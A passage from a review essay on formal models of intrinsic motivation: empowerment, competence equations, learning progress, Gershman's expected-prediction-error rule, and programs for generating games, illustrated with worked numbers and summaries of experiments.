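
**Effectance.** The best-known candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the idea was to unify drives as different as making money, leading a gang and keeping one's blood sugar at a good level. In its simplest form, the empowerment of a state s is

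E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing only the next state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the available actions. If Ruth can play four chords that all sound different, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she takes the strings off, it is 0. If she knows only two chords and plays the other one by mistake one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

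*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and control. A badly tuned radio produces varied noise, but if Ruth's actions don't affect the noise, it adds nothing to her empowerment. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence counts only if the agent can observe it. For sequences of actions, empowerment depends on what the modeller counts as the outcome. Suppose Ruth plays three chords in a row. If only the last chord counts, her empowerment is still 2 bits, but if the whole tune counts, there are 64 possible tunes and her empowerment is 6 bits. The original definition uses the end state, while *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the whole path.

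The 2026 paper calls empowerment "potential influence" and stresses that the best mixture of actions is used to score a state, not to predict how the person will act. This makes empowerment an awkward match for effectance, because White was describing the feeling of having had an effect, whereas Ruth has 2 bits of empowerment even while the guitar is untouched.

Lintunen and colleagues match effectance to a different formula, from a 2020 system called RIDE, which rewards changes that have actually happened:

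reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

The numerator is the size of the change in the agent's internal description φ of its surroundings, and N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state. If a chord changes Ruth's description by 6 units, she gets a reward of 6 the first time, 3 the fourth time and 2 the ninth. This decline fits White's account, in which effectance fades once a situation offers no new possibilities.

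The formula also requires that, to feel effectance, an agent be able to tell the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway, a condition not stated in self-determination theory. RIDE does this by learning a description that leaves out whatever the agent cannot affect. People make the distinction less reliably, and someone who presses a broken button just before the lift arrives may feel effective. A psychologist who wants to use the formula has to decide whether that mistaken feeling counts as effectance.

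**Skill use.** Here Lintunen and colleagues do turn to empowerment, in a version that applies to whole skills instead of single actions. The agent picks a skill g, carries it out, and gets the reward

log q(g | start, end) − log p(g | start)

where p is the probability that it would pick that skill and q is the probability that a trained guesser gives to g after seeing only the start and end states. If Ruth picks among four skills equally often and the guesser is always right, she earns 2 bits each time. If the guesser is only half sure, she earns 1 bit. If she picks the same skill nine times in ten, that skill earns her at most 0.15 bits, so the formula favours a wide repertoire. Its hidden condition is that the agent can tell its own skills apart.

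**Task performance.** One system imagines a goal g and receives the reward −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖, the negative distance between the state it reaches and the goal. This resembles distance from a set point, except that the agent chooses the target. Unlike effectance, the formula requires a goal set before the action and a way to measure the distance to it. It also ignores difficulty, since the agent gets the maximum reward, zero, for reaching any goal, even one that takes no skill.

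**Capacity growth.** The simplest formula for getting better at one skill is success now minus success last time. The agent has to remember how well it did before and measure both attempts on the same scale. For acquiring new skills, Lintunen and colleagues cite a 2004 system that learns a new skill whenever it meets a "salient" event, such as a light going on. When it reaches the event, its reward is 1 − P, where P is roughly the probability it had assigned to getting there. If P is 0.2, the reward is 0.8. The reward shrinks towards zero as the agent masters the skill. The designers decided in advance which events were salient, so the formula doesn't explain how a person would come to value some new skills and not others.

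Lintunen and colleagues found that measures of improvement fit parts of skill use, task performance and capacity growth. They took this as some support for treating competence as a single need, but they could not see how effectance, success at an intended task and the acquisition of new skills are formally related.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most evidence about competence in people comes from questionnaires. Deterding and colleagues examined three widely used ones, which have 16 competence items in total. They class ten of these as task performance, including "I was pretty skilled at this activity" and "I feel competent to achieve my goals". Only one item, "I have been able to learn interesting new skills recently", measures growth. No item covers whether the person's actions had visible effects. One item, about rarely getting a chance to show how capable one is, comes close to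 measuring skill use.

Deterding and colleagues add that this does not invalidate the questionnaires, which predict many outcomes well. People's answers to items about performance might reflect their overall sense of competence. But a questionnaire about performance could miss a real benefit, for example if a teacher's new method gives pupils a strong sense of progress while they are still getting most answers wrong. A 2024 questionnaire for video games, which Ryan helped to write, aims to cover both performance and growth.

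### Optimal challenge

Self-determination theory predicts that intrinsically motivated people will look for optimal challenges, tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Its founders have described the optimal difficulty inconsistently. In 1985 they wrote that such people prefer tasks on which they have less than an even chance of success, but in 2017 they wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of the tasks they take on, with very hard ones only now and then. Researchers have measured challenge in so many ways that a 2015 meta-analysis could not meaningfully combine the results.

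If competence is defined simply as success, no intermediate level of challenge is optimal. A task with a 90 per cent chance of success is better than one with a 50 per cent chance, and a task that nobody could fail is best.

The psychologist John Atkinson had proposed a way round this in 1957. He assumed that success is worth more on a harder task, and set its value at 1 − p, where p is the chance of success. Expected satisfaction is then

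p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, is 0.09 for an easy task with p = 0.9, 0.25 for p = 0.5, and 0.09 for a hard task with p = 0.1. In his full theory, Atkinson multiplied this product by the strength of a person's motive to succeed minus that of their motive to avoid failure. For someone more afraid of failing than keen to succeed, the result is negative and the middle task is the worst choice.

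The peak at exactly one half depends on how fast value grows with difficulty. If value is (1 − p)², the best chance of success is one third, which fits what Deci and Ryan wrote in 1985. If value is the square root of 1 − p, the best chance is two thirds, which is closer to what they wrote in 2017. Choosing between these curves would require data on people's choices. Atkinson's formula also depends only on the present chance of success, so calling a coin toss scores 0.25, the same as a song that Ruth plays correctly half the time, even though she can get better at the song and not at calling the toss.

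Deterding and colleagues built a small model in which tasks can be learned. Let s(t) be the person's degree of success after t repetitions, from 0 to 1. They compare two equations for satisfaction C:

C(t) = s(t)  (task performance)

C(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1)  (capacity growth)

Success follows a standard learning curve that rises towards 1. With their settings, and with s₀ for success on the first attempt, the curve is

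s(t) = 1 − (1 − s₀) × 2 / (1 + e^(0.2t))

They consider an easy, a medium and a hard task. The two equations give these values:

| Task | Success after 1 repetition | Growth at 1st repetition | Success after 15 repetitions | Growth at 15th repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (s₀ = 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Medium (s₀ = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| Hard (s₀ = 0.1) | 0.19 | 0.090 | 0.91 | 0.018 |

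If satisfaction is defined as success, the easy task gives the most at every point, but it gives none if satisfaction is defined as growth, in which case the hard task gives the most. The growth equation also predicts when people will switch tasks. By the fifteenth repetition of the medium task, Ruth's satisfaction has fallen to 0.010, and she could get five times as much by starting a new medium task.

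Each equation fits some of the evidence and conflicts with the rest. Recent studies of games found that players report feeling more competent as the challenge falls, which fits the success equation. But people who are free to choose often pick very hard games and keep playing after many defeats, which fits the growth equation. Deterding and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the conflict because they were measuring different things under the same name. Early studies of challenge recorded which tasks people chose and how long they worked on them, while studies of feedback asked people how competent they felt. This explanation is plausible, though Deterding and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the tasks could also explain the results.

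The hard task's advantage depends on the assumption that all the tasks are equally learnable. If the learning rate for the hard task falls from 0.2 to 0.02, its first repetition produces growth of only 0.009, and the medium task becomes the better choice. Growth therefore favours hard tasks only when practice improves performance quickly. The model also assumes that people know exactly how well they did. Real performance is uneven, so comparing each attempt with the previous one would make satisfaction fluctuate, and an average over several attempts might work better.

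### Are needs black boxes?

In the toy model, people choose tasks to satisfy a need for competence. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that psychologists should specify the mental processes that produce the behaviour attributed to such needs, because a need alone explains little. Suppose a psychologist says that Ruth explores new chords because she has a need for competence. This helps predict that she will also enjoy puzzles, but it doesn't explain what goes on in her mind when she reaches for the guitar.

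The vagueness also causes practical problems. A researcher who wants to know whether competence improves exam results might control for self-esteem. But if self-esteem is part of competence, this would remove part of what the researcher wants to study, and the definition is too loose to determine whether it is.

Murayama and Jach sketch an alternative in which information is itself a reward. A person notices a gap in her knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, looks for the answer and feels rewarded on finding it. The new knowledge reveals more gaps, so the process continues. An agent built this way would explore and learn for a long time, as if it had a need for competence, although nothing in its program represents one. On this view, the need is a label that people give to a pattern of behaviour caused by these processes.

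In *Beyond reductionism*, Sheldon and Ryan (2025) reply on behalf of self-determination theory that explaining what moves people to act requires a broad account of what they are trying to do. They argue that the alternative relies on such motives without naming them. For example, Ruth may notice that she doesn't know a chord and feel no wish to learn it. Something has to make the gap matter to her, and a wish to know or master things is the obvious candidate. Sheldon and Ryan also cite interventions that support people's needs and change their behaviour as evidence that needs are real causes.

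In their response to the critics, Murayama and Jach concede that their sketch assumes people act on knowledge gaps and does not yet explain how people detect those gaps. They are less persuaded by the evidence from interventions. An experiment that trains teachers to support their pupils can show that the training works, but it is much harder to show that it works by satisfying a particular need. This objection is fair, and it is strengthened by the fact that the questionnaires mostly measure one facet of competence.

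Some readers thought Murayama and Jach were calling for the abolition of needs, but the two deny this. They agree with one commentator, Jurjako, who likened needs to useful fictions such as the equator, which helps people to navigate without causing anything. They want an account of the steps by which the mind produces motivated behaviour. They give the example of two people who both multiply correctly, one by adding repeatedly and the other by working out partial products. Response times could show which method each person uses, because repeated addition takes longer as the multiplier grows.

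An equation alone does not meet this demand. Murayama and Jach note that Atkinson's formula is mathematical but does not explain where a person's expectation of success comes from or how the quantities influence one another over time. Psychologists who study achievement motivation answered that their field has no black-box problem. Elliot and Sommet (2025), in *Needed*, largely agreed with the critique and called for clear definitions and a hierarchy of motivation constructs.

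Deterding and colleagues take a position between these two views. They think self-determination theory lacks an account of the mental steps by which a need leads to action, and that such an account would add to the theory without replacing it. Deci sketched one in 1980, in which a person becomes aware that some goal could satisfy a need, adopts it, and then acts and checks repeatedly until the need is satisfied. Nobody turned the sketch into a formal model, and later presentations of the theory left it out.

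Their toy model supports Murayama and Jach's complaint that the need for competence is loosely defined, since two reasonable versions of it lead to opposite choices. But neither equation explains why success or improvement is satisfying, which is the part of the concept Sheldon and Ryan want to keep.

Programs can also help with arguments over how many psychological needs people have. Some psychologists have proposed a separate need for novelty, partly because questionnaire answers about novelty and competence form distinct clusters. Deterding and colleagues point out that some artificial agents that pursue only improvement seek out new situations as a by-product. One mechanism can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour, though people may still have a separate mechanism for each.

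### Which formulas have faced human data

Some evidence from human players supports empowerment. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated aim and no visible score. They calculated each player's empowerment from the effects the player's actions had produced. Players with higher empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, as did players who encountered a wider variety of states. Information gained per step was not linked to achievements. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising.

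These correlations do not show that players were seeking empowerment. The way empowerment was measured may also produce part of the correlation. Lidayan and colleagues added up empowerment over every state in the game and treated the results of untried actions as unpredictable, so those actions contributed little or none. A player who discovers more of the game for any reason will therefore tend to score higher.

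Lidayan and colleagues cite an earlier test that looked more directly at choices. In Little Alchemy, a game of combining elements to make new ones, people preferred actions that would open up more possible actions later. This is similar to empowerment, but it counts future options instead of measuring influence in bits. Another study they cite linked empowerment to flow, the experience of being completely absorbed in an activity.

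Researchers have tested Atkinson's formula on people for decades. In 1960 he and George Litwin let students choose how far to stand from the peg in a ring-toss game. Students with a strong achievement motive and little anxiety favoured the middle distances most strongly, as the formula predicts. But the anxious students also tended to prefer the middle, which the formula predicts they would avoid.

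The other formulas have less evidence behind them. The rewards for impact, distinguishable skills, closeness to an imagined goal and new salient events come from work on artificial agents, and Lintunen and colleagues offer no test of them on people. Researchers have tested whether success and improvement (known as learning progress) guide which task people choose. Neither has been tested as an equation for how competent people feel, since Deterding and colleagues collected no data.

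On the hard task in the toy model, satisfaction should rise from 0.19 to 0.91 over fifteen repetitions if it depends on success, and fall from 0.090 to 0.018 if it depends on growth. A fairly simple test would be to have people rate their satisfaction after every attempt and see whether the ratings rise or fall, as long as the questions cover more than how well they did.

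## Choosing what to practise by learning progress

Nobody tells Ruth what to practise on her guitar. She could play a song she knows, start a new one or attempt a piece far beyond her. Engineers face the same problem when they want a machine to keep learning after it has run out of assigned tasks. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys machines that set their own goals and judge whether they have reached them. Such agents are called *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

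An autotelic agent needs a rule for choosing among its goals, and the most obvious rules fail. Suppose Ruth compares her present success at five activities with her success a month ago:

| Activity | Success a month ago | Success now | Errors now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old favourite | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A new song | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| A piece far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
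| Calling coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A neglected song | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

If the musician is rewarded for success, she will keep playing the old favourite. Some artificial agents are rewarded for errors so that they explore what they don't yet know, but the same reward would keep her failing at the impossible piece. Some of the agents that Colas and colleagues describe aim for goals of medium difficulty instead. Like Atkinson's formula, that rule doesn't distinguish the new song from the coin tosses, because both are of medium difficulty.

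Learning progress, shown in the last column of the table, is the change in performance over time. It is zero for the old favourite, the impossible piece and the coin, so it avoids all three traps.

### How robots use it

The idea of choosing what to practise by learning progress dates from the early 1990s, when it meant progress in predicting what would happen next. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested rewarding progress in competence as well. A typical agent of this kind sorts its possible goals into groups and tries some from each. It compares its recent success in each group with its earlier success and practises most in the groups where the difference is largest. Once it has mastered a group, its progress there falls to zero and it moves on. It therefore works from easier goals to harder ones without being given an order to follow. Robots trained in this way have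 learned to use one tool to operate another.

Most of these agents ignore the sign of the change, so the neglected song attracts Ruth as much as the new one does. This lets an agent return to skills it is losing. One system described in the survey multiplies the size of the change by the failure rate, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the new song and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the neglected one. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) defend ignoring the sign against psychologists who use a different formula, and call for experiments on which version people follow.

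Measuring progress also takes time, because the agent has to try a goal repeatedly before it can detect a change. This becomes impractical with thousands of possible goals, unless an expert groups them in advance. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) address this problem with language-model agents that learn to predict their own progress.

According to *The Curious U*, a comparison of theories of curiosity, learning progress predicts a preference for tasks of medium difficulty only for some learning curves, although it is often credited with explaining why people have that preference. If performance rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, progress is greatest in the middle. If performance rises fastest at the start, as in the toy model of competence in the previous section, the newest task offers the most progress.

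### A free choice that includes an impossible task

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use learning progress to choose tasks. Each of the 382 online participants received one dollar, however well they did. On every turn a participant chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right.

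In the easiest family, a single visible feature varied and determined the food. In the second, one feature still determined the food, but another varied without affecting it. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone made 15 compulsory guesses per family and then 250 guesses on families they chose freely.

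The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. This group spent 36.9 per cent of their free guesses on the random family, above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The other 186, who were told only to finish, spent 23.4 per cent there and preferred the easiest family, at 33.0 per cent. Trying to learn therefore led many people to spend guesses on a family they could not learn, which following learning progress is supposed to prevent. It also had benefits, since 88 of the instructed participants mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the others.

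Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as a weighted sum:

U = w₁ × success + w₂ × progress

Success is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those turns and the share correct in the last nine. A softmax turns the sums into choice probabilities. The rival models used success alone, progress alone or neither.

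The combined model had an average AIC of 492.0, compared with 693.1 (2 × 250 × ln 4) for a model that picks among the four families at random. It had the lowest AIC for 70.7 per cent of the instructed participants and 74.0 per cent of the others, and it beat each person's next-best model by about 22 points on average. This margin varied considerably, and the combined model led by two points or more for only about six people in ten. Both weights still mattered when the researchers added a term for how often the person had already chosen a family, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

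The fitted weights support the theory less than the AIC scores do. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.06 in the instructed group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many participants must have had negative weights, which means they avoided families on which their performance was changing. The experiment is better evidence that people keep track of progress than that they generally seek it.

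Among participants whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64.3 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35.0 per cent of those who were mainly drawn to families they got wrong. The progress-driven group also spent less time on the random family. But the weights and the mastery scores come from the same sequence of choices, so the difference may not mean that seeking progress helped people learn. Someone who stays with the third family until its rule becomes clear will master it and show a burst of progress while choosing it, whatever her reason for staying.

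The measure of progress is also flawed because it counts luck as progress. When someone guesses at random, the two shares of correct guesses differ by about 0.14 on average, because the measure uses the absolute difference and so chance rises and falls don't cancel out. Someone who gets three of her first six guesses right, then discovers the rule and makes no more mistakes, scores 0.30 (all of the last nine against seven of the first ten). By this measure, the random family is about half as interesting as a real discovery.

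In *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021) reanalysed data from 159 participants who had not been told to learn. They replaced the fixed window with a fast and a slow running average and measured progress as the gap between them. They also added uncertainty, meaning how much the feedback varied, and the change in uncertainty. Of the 16 possible combinations, the one that most often fitted best contained success, change in success and change in uncertainty. For 91.8 per cent of participants, at least one of the new models fitted better than the original. The study improves the analysis of the first experiment but does not replicate it, because it uses the same participants and choices.

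Two studies using different tasks provide independent support. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), participants explored several environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They stayed longer where they were making more progress, and when they left they tended to choose an environment that was new to them or promised more progress. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that both factors also influenced 102 Dutch four-year-olds who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. These results extend the basic finding to children and to other kinds of learning. They provide less evidence about whether progress keeps people away from impossible tasks, since the patterns in both studies were learnable.

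### Progress before the first success

A person trying to open a combination lock fails on every attempt until the last one. Her learning progress, measured by performance, is zero until then, but each wrong combination leaves fewer to try. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of progress *latent* learning progress. An agent can detect it only if it knows roughly how many possibilities there are and remembers which it has tried.

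They tested the idea on 175 students in a game about alchemy. On each of 144 turns, a student chose one of six potions and tried to brew it by adding ingredients in order. Some potions needed two of four available ingredients, which allows 12 recipes, and others needed all four, which allows 24. The flask filled if the recipe was right and stayed empty otherwise. Nobody asked the students to learn the recipes, paid them for success, or told them there would be a test at the end.

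Students tended to choose what they had not yet mastered. They succeeded on 51 per cent of attempts at two-ingredient potions and 33 per cent at four-ingredient ones, but chose each of the harder potions more often. One four-ingredient recipe joined two of the short recipes. Students who solved it needed 16.7 attempts on average, against 22.1 for a comparable recipe without this shortcut, so at least some were reasoning about the game's structure.

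The researchers compared five models of potion choice. All included past success. One added nothing else, and the others added ordinary learning progress, latent progress, a preference for potions with linked recipes, or both of the last two. Their formula for latent progress counts what is left to try:

L = 1 − (recipes tried / recipes possible), and L = 0 once the potion is solved

For a two-ingredient potion, L is 0.75 after three failures and 0.25 after nine. It therefore falls as the student gets closer to the answer, and a student who likes to finish what she has nearly solved will have a negative weight on it. The average fitted weights were in fact negative for both past success and L. With weights of −4 and −3, which are close to those averages, three potions compare as follows:

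| Potion | Success | L | Attraction | Chance of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 | 0 | −4 | 3% |
| Nine of 12 recipes ruled out | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 87% |
| Not yet tried | 0 | 1 | −3 | 9% |

The model with past success and latent progress accounted best for the students' choices, with an average share of 0.63 across the sample. The same model with an added preference for linked recipes had a share of 0.22, and the model with ordinary learning progress had 0.12. The probability that the first model was the most common one in the population was practically 1.

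Molinaro and colleagues tested whether L merely records how long a student has been stuck on one potion, which would make stubbornness look like latent progress. They added a tendency to repeat choices to every model, and the version with latent progress still won, with a share of 0.70. It also won when they counted the recipes already tried instead of those remaining. Both results support the general idea, but because both counts work, the data do not settle the formula. Counting the remaining recipes puts an untried potion at the opposite end of the scale from a solved one, whereas counting the recipes tried gives both a score of zero.

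The task also favoured latent progress. Each potion had one correct recipe, the feedback was always accurate and there were few possibilities. When Ruth practises guitar, she cannot list the remaining ways to play a difficult bar and cross them off. Every potion was also solvable. If one had been impossible, each failure would still have counted as progress under the formula until the student had ruled out all 12 recipes. Latent progress explains why people sensibly persist through a run of failures, but unlike ordinary progress, it does little to stop them persisting at a hopeless task.

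Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave the same game to five language models, most of them leading models of 2025, and compared them with the original 175 students. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions more successfully than the students while they could choose freely, but did worse in the final test, which covered every potion. They had mostly repeated a recipe they already knew, as an agent does when success is its only reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, learned nearly all the recipes. The study compared only behaviour, so it does not show whether any of these models tracks its progress.

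### Choosing goals by expected surprise

In these experiments, progress is one more term in a formula for choosing tasks. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) looks for a single principle from which an agent could derive its goals. He defines a subjective function as a rule that scores possible goals by the agent's own internal state, so two agents in the same surroundings may rightly choose differently. His main candidate is expected prediction error, the total prediction error an agent can expect while pursuing a goal.

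At each step the prediction error δ is the reward received, plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value, minus the estimate for the present state. Added up over time, the later estimates cancel in the same way as the drives did in the proof about hunger, which leaves

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = V − V̂

Here V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it at the start. The cancellation works only if the estimates stay fixed, or nearly so, while the errors are added up. For three songs that Ruth might practise, the rule gives:

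| Song | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvable | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximises value would choose the mastered song every evening, whereas one that maximises expected prediction error would choose the improvable song until its estimate reached 0.7, and then look for something else.

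But Ruth does not know the true value. If she knew it was 0.7, her estimate would be 0.7 and the song would not surprise her, so she needs some other clue to where good surprises are likely. Gershman accepts that the rule for choosing goals has to anticipate such errors in estimated value, and says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The closest existing method he cites learns from experience how large an error to expect from each action. Extended to goals, it would favour those that have recently gone better than expected, which in practice is close to choosing by learning progress.

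It differs from most robots' learning progress in keeping the sign. Good and bad luck at calling coin tosses therefore cancel out, and the coin loses its appeal. Gershman also argues that an agent attracted to both positive and negative errors could spend a lot of time in unpleasant states. But keeping the sign is a disadvantage with the neglected song. If Ruth still expects 0.9 but would now manage only 0.7, the score is −0.2, so she avoids the song just when she is getting worse at it. The song can attract her again only after she has lowered her expectations.

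### Can an agent fool the rule?

Gershman gives five criteria for a good subjective function. It should lead the agent to cover a wide range of goals rather than circle among a few. It should expand that range efficiently, by having the agent take on goals it can achieve and move on promptly once it has achieved them. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes, such as the prediction errors it needs for ordinary learning. It should be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself. Finally, it should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the agent or of its surroundings. Gershman argues that expected prediction error meets the first four criteria but only asserts that it meets the fifth.

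Self-deception is a serious risk for an agent that chooses its own rewards, because it could assign a high reward to every state and then have no reason to act. Scoring the chosen rewards by expected prediction error removes the benefit of doing this. If every state is highly rewarding and the agent expects it to be, the actual value V equals the predicted value V̂ and the score is zero.

The agent could also cheat in the opposite direction, by keeping its expectations low so that every success comes as a surprise. Gershman replies that an agent which slows down its learning to do this will perform worse and lose value. His reply relies on a second version of the rule, in which value also counts for its own sake:

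score = αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the mastered song gives Ruth a score of 0.45 if she is honest about its value. If she convinces herself that its value is only 0.1, and her playing suffers so that its true value falls to 0.4, her score drops to 0.35. With α = 0, the same self-deception raises her score from 0 to 0.3. If she can believe the low value without playing any worse, her score at α = 0.5 rises to 0.85.

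Raising α reduces the gain from false modesty but brings back the first kind of cheating. An agent that inflates every value to 10, and expects 10, scores 5 when α is 0.5. The argument that the rule is hard to game therefore only partly succeeds, because each version prevents one deception but allows the other. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

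### Old findings and new tests

Gershman connects the rule to a wide range of earlier findings. People soon get used to good fortune, and a 1978 study found that lottery winners were generally no happier than others. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. Many people prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is smaller. Each result fits the idea that improvement on expectations matters more than the level reached, but most concern pleasure or payment rather than the choice of goals.

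Gershman's account of curiosity is more flexible than it should be. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. Expected prediction error explains this, because someone who is too optimistic can expect bad surprises. But pigeons prefer a 50 per cent chance of food to a certainty if coloured lights signal the outcome early. Gershman explains this by supposing that the birds underestimate the reward and can expect good surprises. Both explanations are possible, but unless someone measures expectations separately, the theory can fit either seeking or avoiding information.

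Children's play raises a similar problem. When experimenters asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but when asked to play a game that involved getting a pencil, they tended to jump for a higher one. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable and more informative results. But an unpredictable jump can turn out worse than expected as well as better, so a reward for prediction errors of either sign explains the jumping at least as well as his rule does.

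The experiments by Ten and by Poli are the most relevant evidence Gershman cites, since their participants did choose what to work on, but nobody has fitted his equation to their choices. All of his evidence comes from reinterpreting data that researchers collected for other purposes. He lists the new tests that the theory needs, including predicting people's choices of goals quantitatively, checking whether differences in α explain differences between people, and changing dopamine activity in animals to see whether their goals change.

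An experiment could also separate his rule from learning progress by giving people an accurate forecast of how much they would improve at each task. Their estimates would then match the true values, so expected prediction error would fall to zero and, under his rule, the improvable task should lose its special appeal. If people choose tasks for the progress itself, they should still want to practise it.

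## Invented games as scoring programs

The volunteers in the experiments on learning progress chose from a fixed list of monster families or potions, but people also make up their own goals. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They wanted a way to write down the varied goals people invent, and a model that could invent new ones.

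Davidson and colleagues write the goal of a game as a reward-producing program, which reads a record of what the player did and what happened, and returns a score. Suppose Ruth decides to throw as many balls as she can into a bin from behind a line. A target state such as "the ball is in the bin" does not capture this goal, because a ball in the bin looks the same whether she threw it from behind the line or walked over and dropped it in. "As many as you can" also has no state that counts as finished. An engineer could add a running count and the place where Ruth released each ball to the state, but every new game would need different additions.

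### A game written out and scored

One participant in their study invented a game with a rule about throwing from a rug, which can serve as the line. In readable form, with one point for each success, it looks like this:

```
GAME: throw balls into the bin from the rug

A success, with any ball, is this sequence:
    at one moment:         the player is on the rug, holding the ball
    from then until the
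    ball stops:            the ball is moving and the player is not holding it
    at one moment:         the ball is still, and it is in the bin

SCORE: the number of successes
```

Ruth makes five throws, taking the red ball back out of the bin before the fourth and again before the fifth:

| Throw | Ball | Where Ruth releases it | Where it stops | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | On the rug | In the bin | 1 |
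| 2 | Blue | On the rug | On the floor | 0 |
| 3 | Blue | Beside the bin | In the bin | 0 |
| 4 | Red | On the rug | In the bin | 1 |
| 5 | Red | On the rug | In the bin | 1 |

Her score is 3, although two balls are in the bin at the end. If the last line of the program counted each ball only once, she would score 1. The program checks her position only at the moment before release, so she may run after the ball while it is in the air. Adding "the player is on the rug" to the second step would forbid that, and one participant invented a game in which the player had to stay on the rug during the throw.

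### From people's games to a fitness function

Davidson and colleagues let people explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the instructions, they had 98 left. They also kept 382 recordings of what people did in the room.

Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a formal language adapted from one that engineers use for planning problems. Every program has rules of play and a scoring rule, and some also state how to set up the room or when the game ends. The games often reused the same building blocks. The researchers found 126 different ones, such as "the ball is moving and the player is not holding it". The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. People also relied on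 common sense about objects, so although a few proposed throwing blocks, nobody proposed stacking balls.

Translating games by hand can introduce errors. The preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) reports a check of the translations against the recordings. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own translated game, and 56 satisfied every part. This is reasonable support for the translations, since participants weren't paid to play well and some may have tried and failed.

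To generate new games, a computer needs a measure of how closely a program resembles one that a person would invent. Davidson and colleagues trained such a measure, called a fitness function, to tell the human games from damaged copies. To make each copy, they deleted a random part of a game's program and had the computer fill the gap with anything the grammar allowed, which could include nonsense such as a bin inside a ball. They made 1,024 copies of each game, 100,352 in all.

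The function describes a program g by 89 features φ, each scaled from 0 to 1, and adds them up using learned weights θ:

f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

Some features measure the size of the program or detect redundant conditions. Others measure whether its parts involve the same objects, or whether any participant had done what the program requires. Training adjusts the weights to raise the softmax probability of picking the human game from a group that also contains damaged games. If the human game scores 3 and two damaged games score 1 and 0, that probability is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.84. If the human game scored 1 instead, the probability would be 0.42.

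As a check, the researchers trained a version on 78 of the games and held out the other 20. It gave the held-out games almost the same average fitness as the training games (36.55 against 36.58).

### Searching for new games

The fitness function scores simple throwing games highest, so a search for the highest score alone would produce little else. Davidson and colleagues therefore used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for good solutions of many different kinds. It keeps an archive of 2,000 cells. Each cell holds one type of game, defined by the kinds and number of its rules and whether the player must set up the room first.

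At each step, the algorithm takes a game from the archive and either changes part of it at random or swaps in part of another game. It then works out which cell the new game belongs in, and adds the game to the archive if that cell is empty or holds a game with lower fitness.

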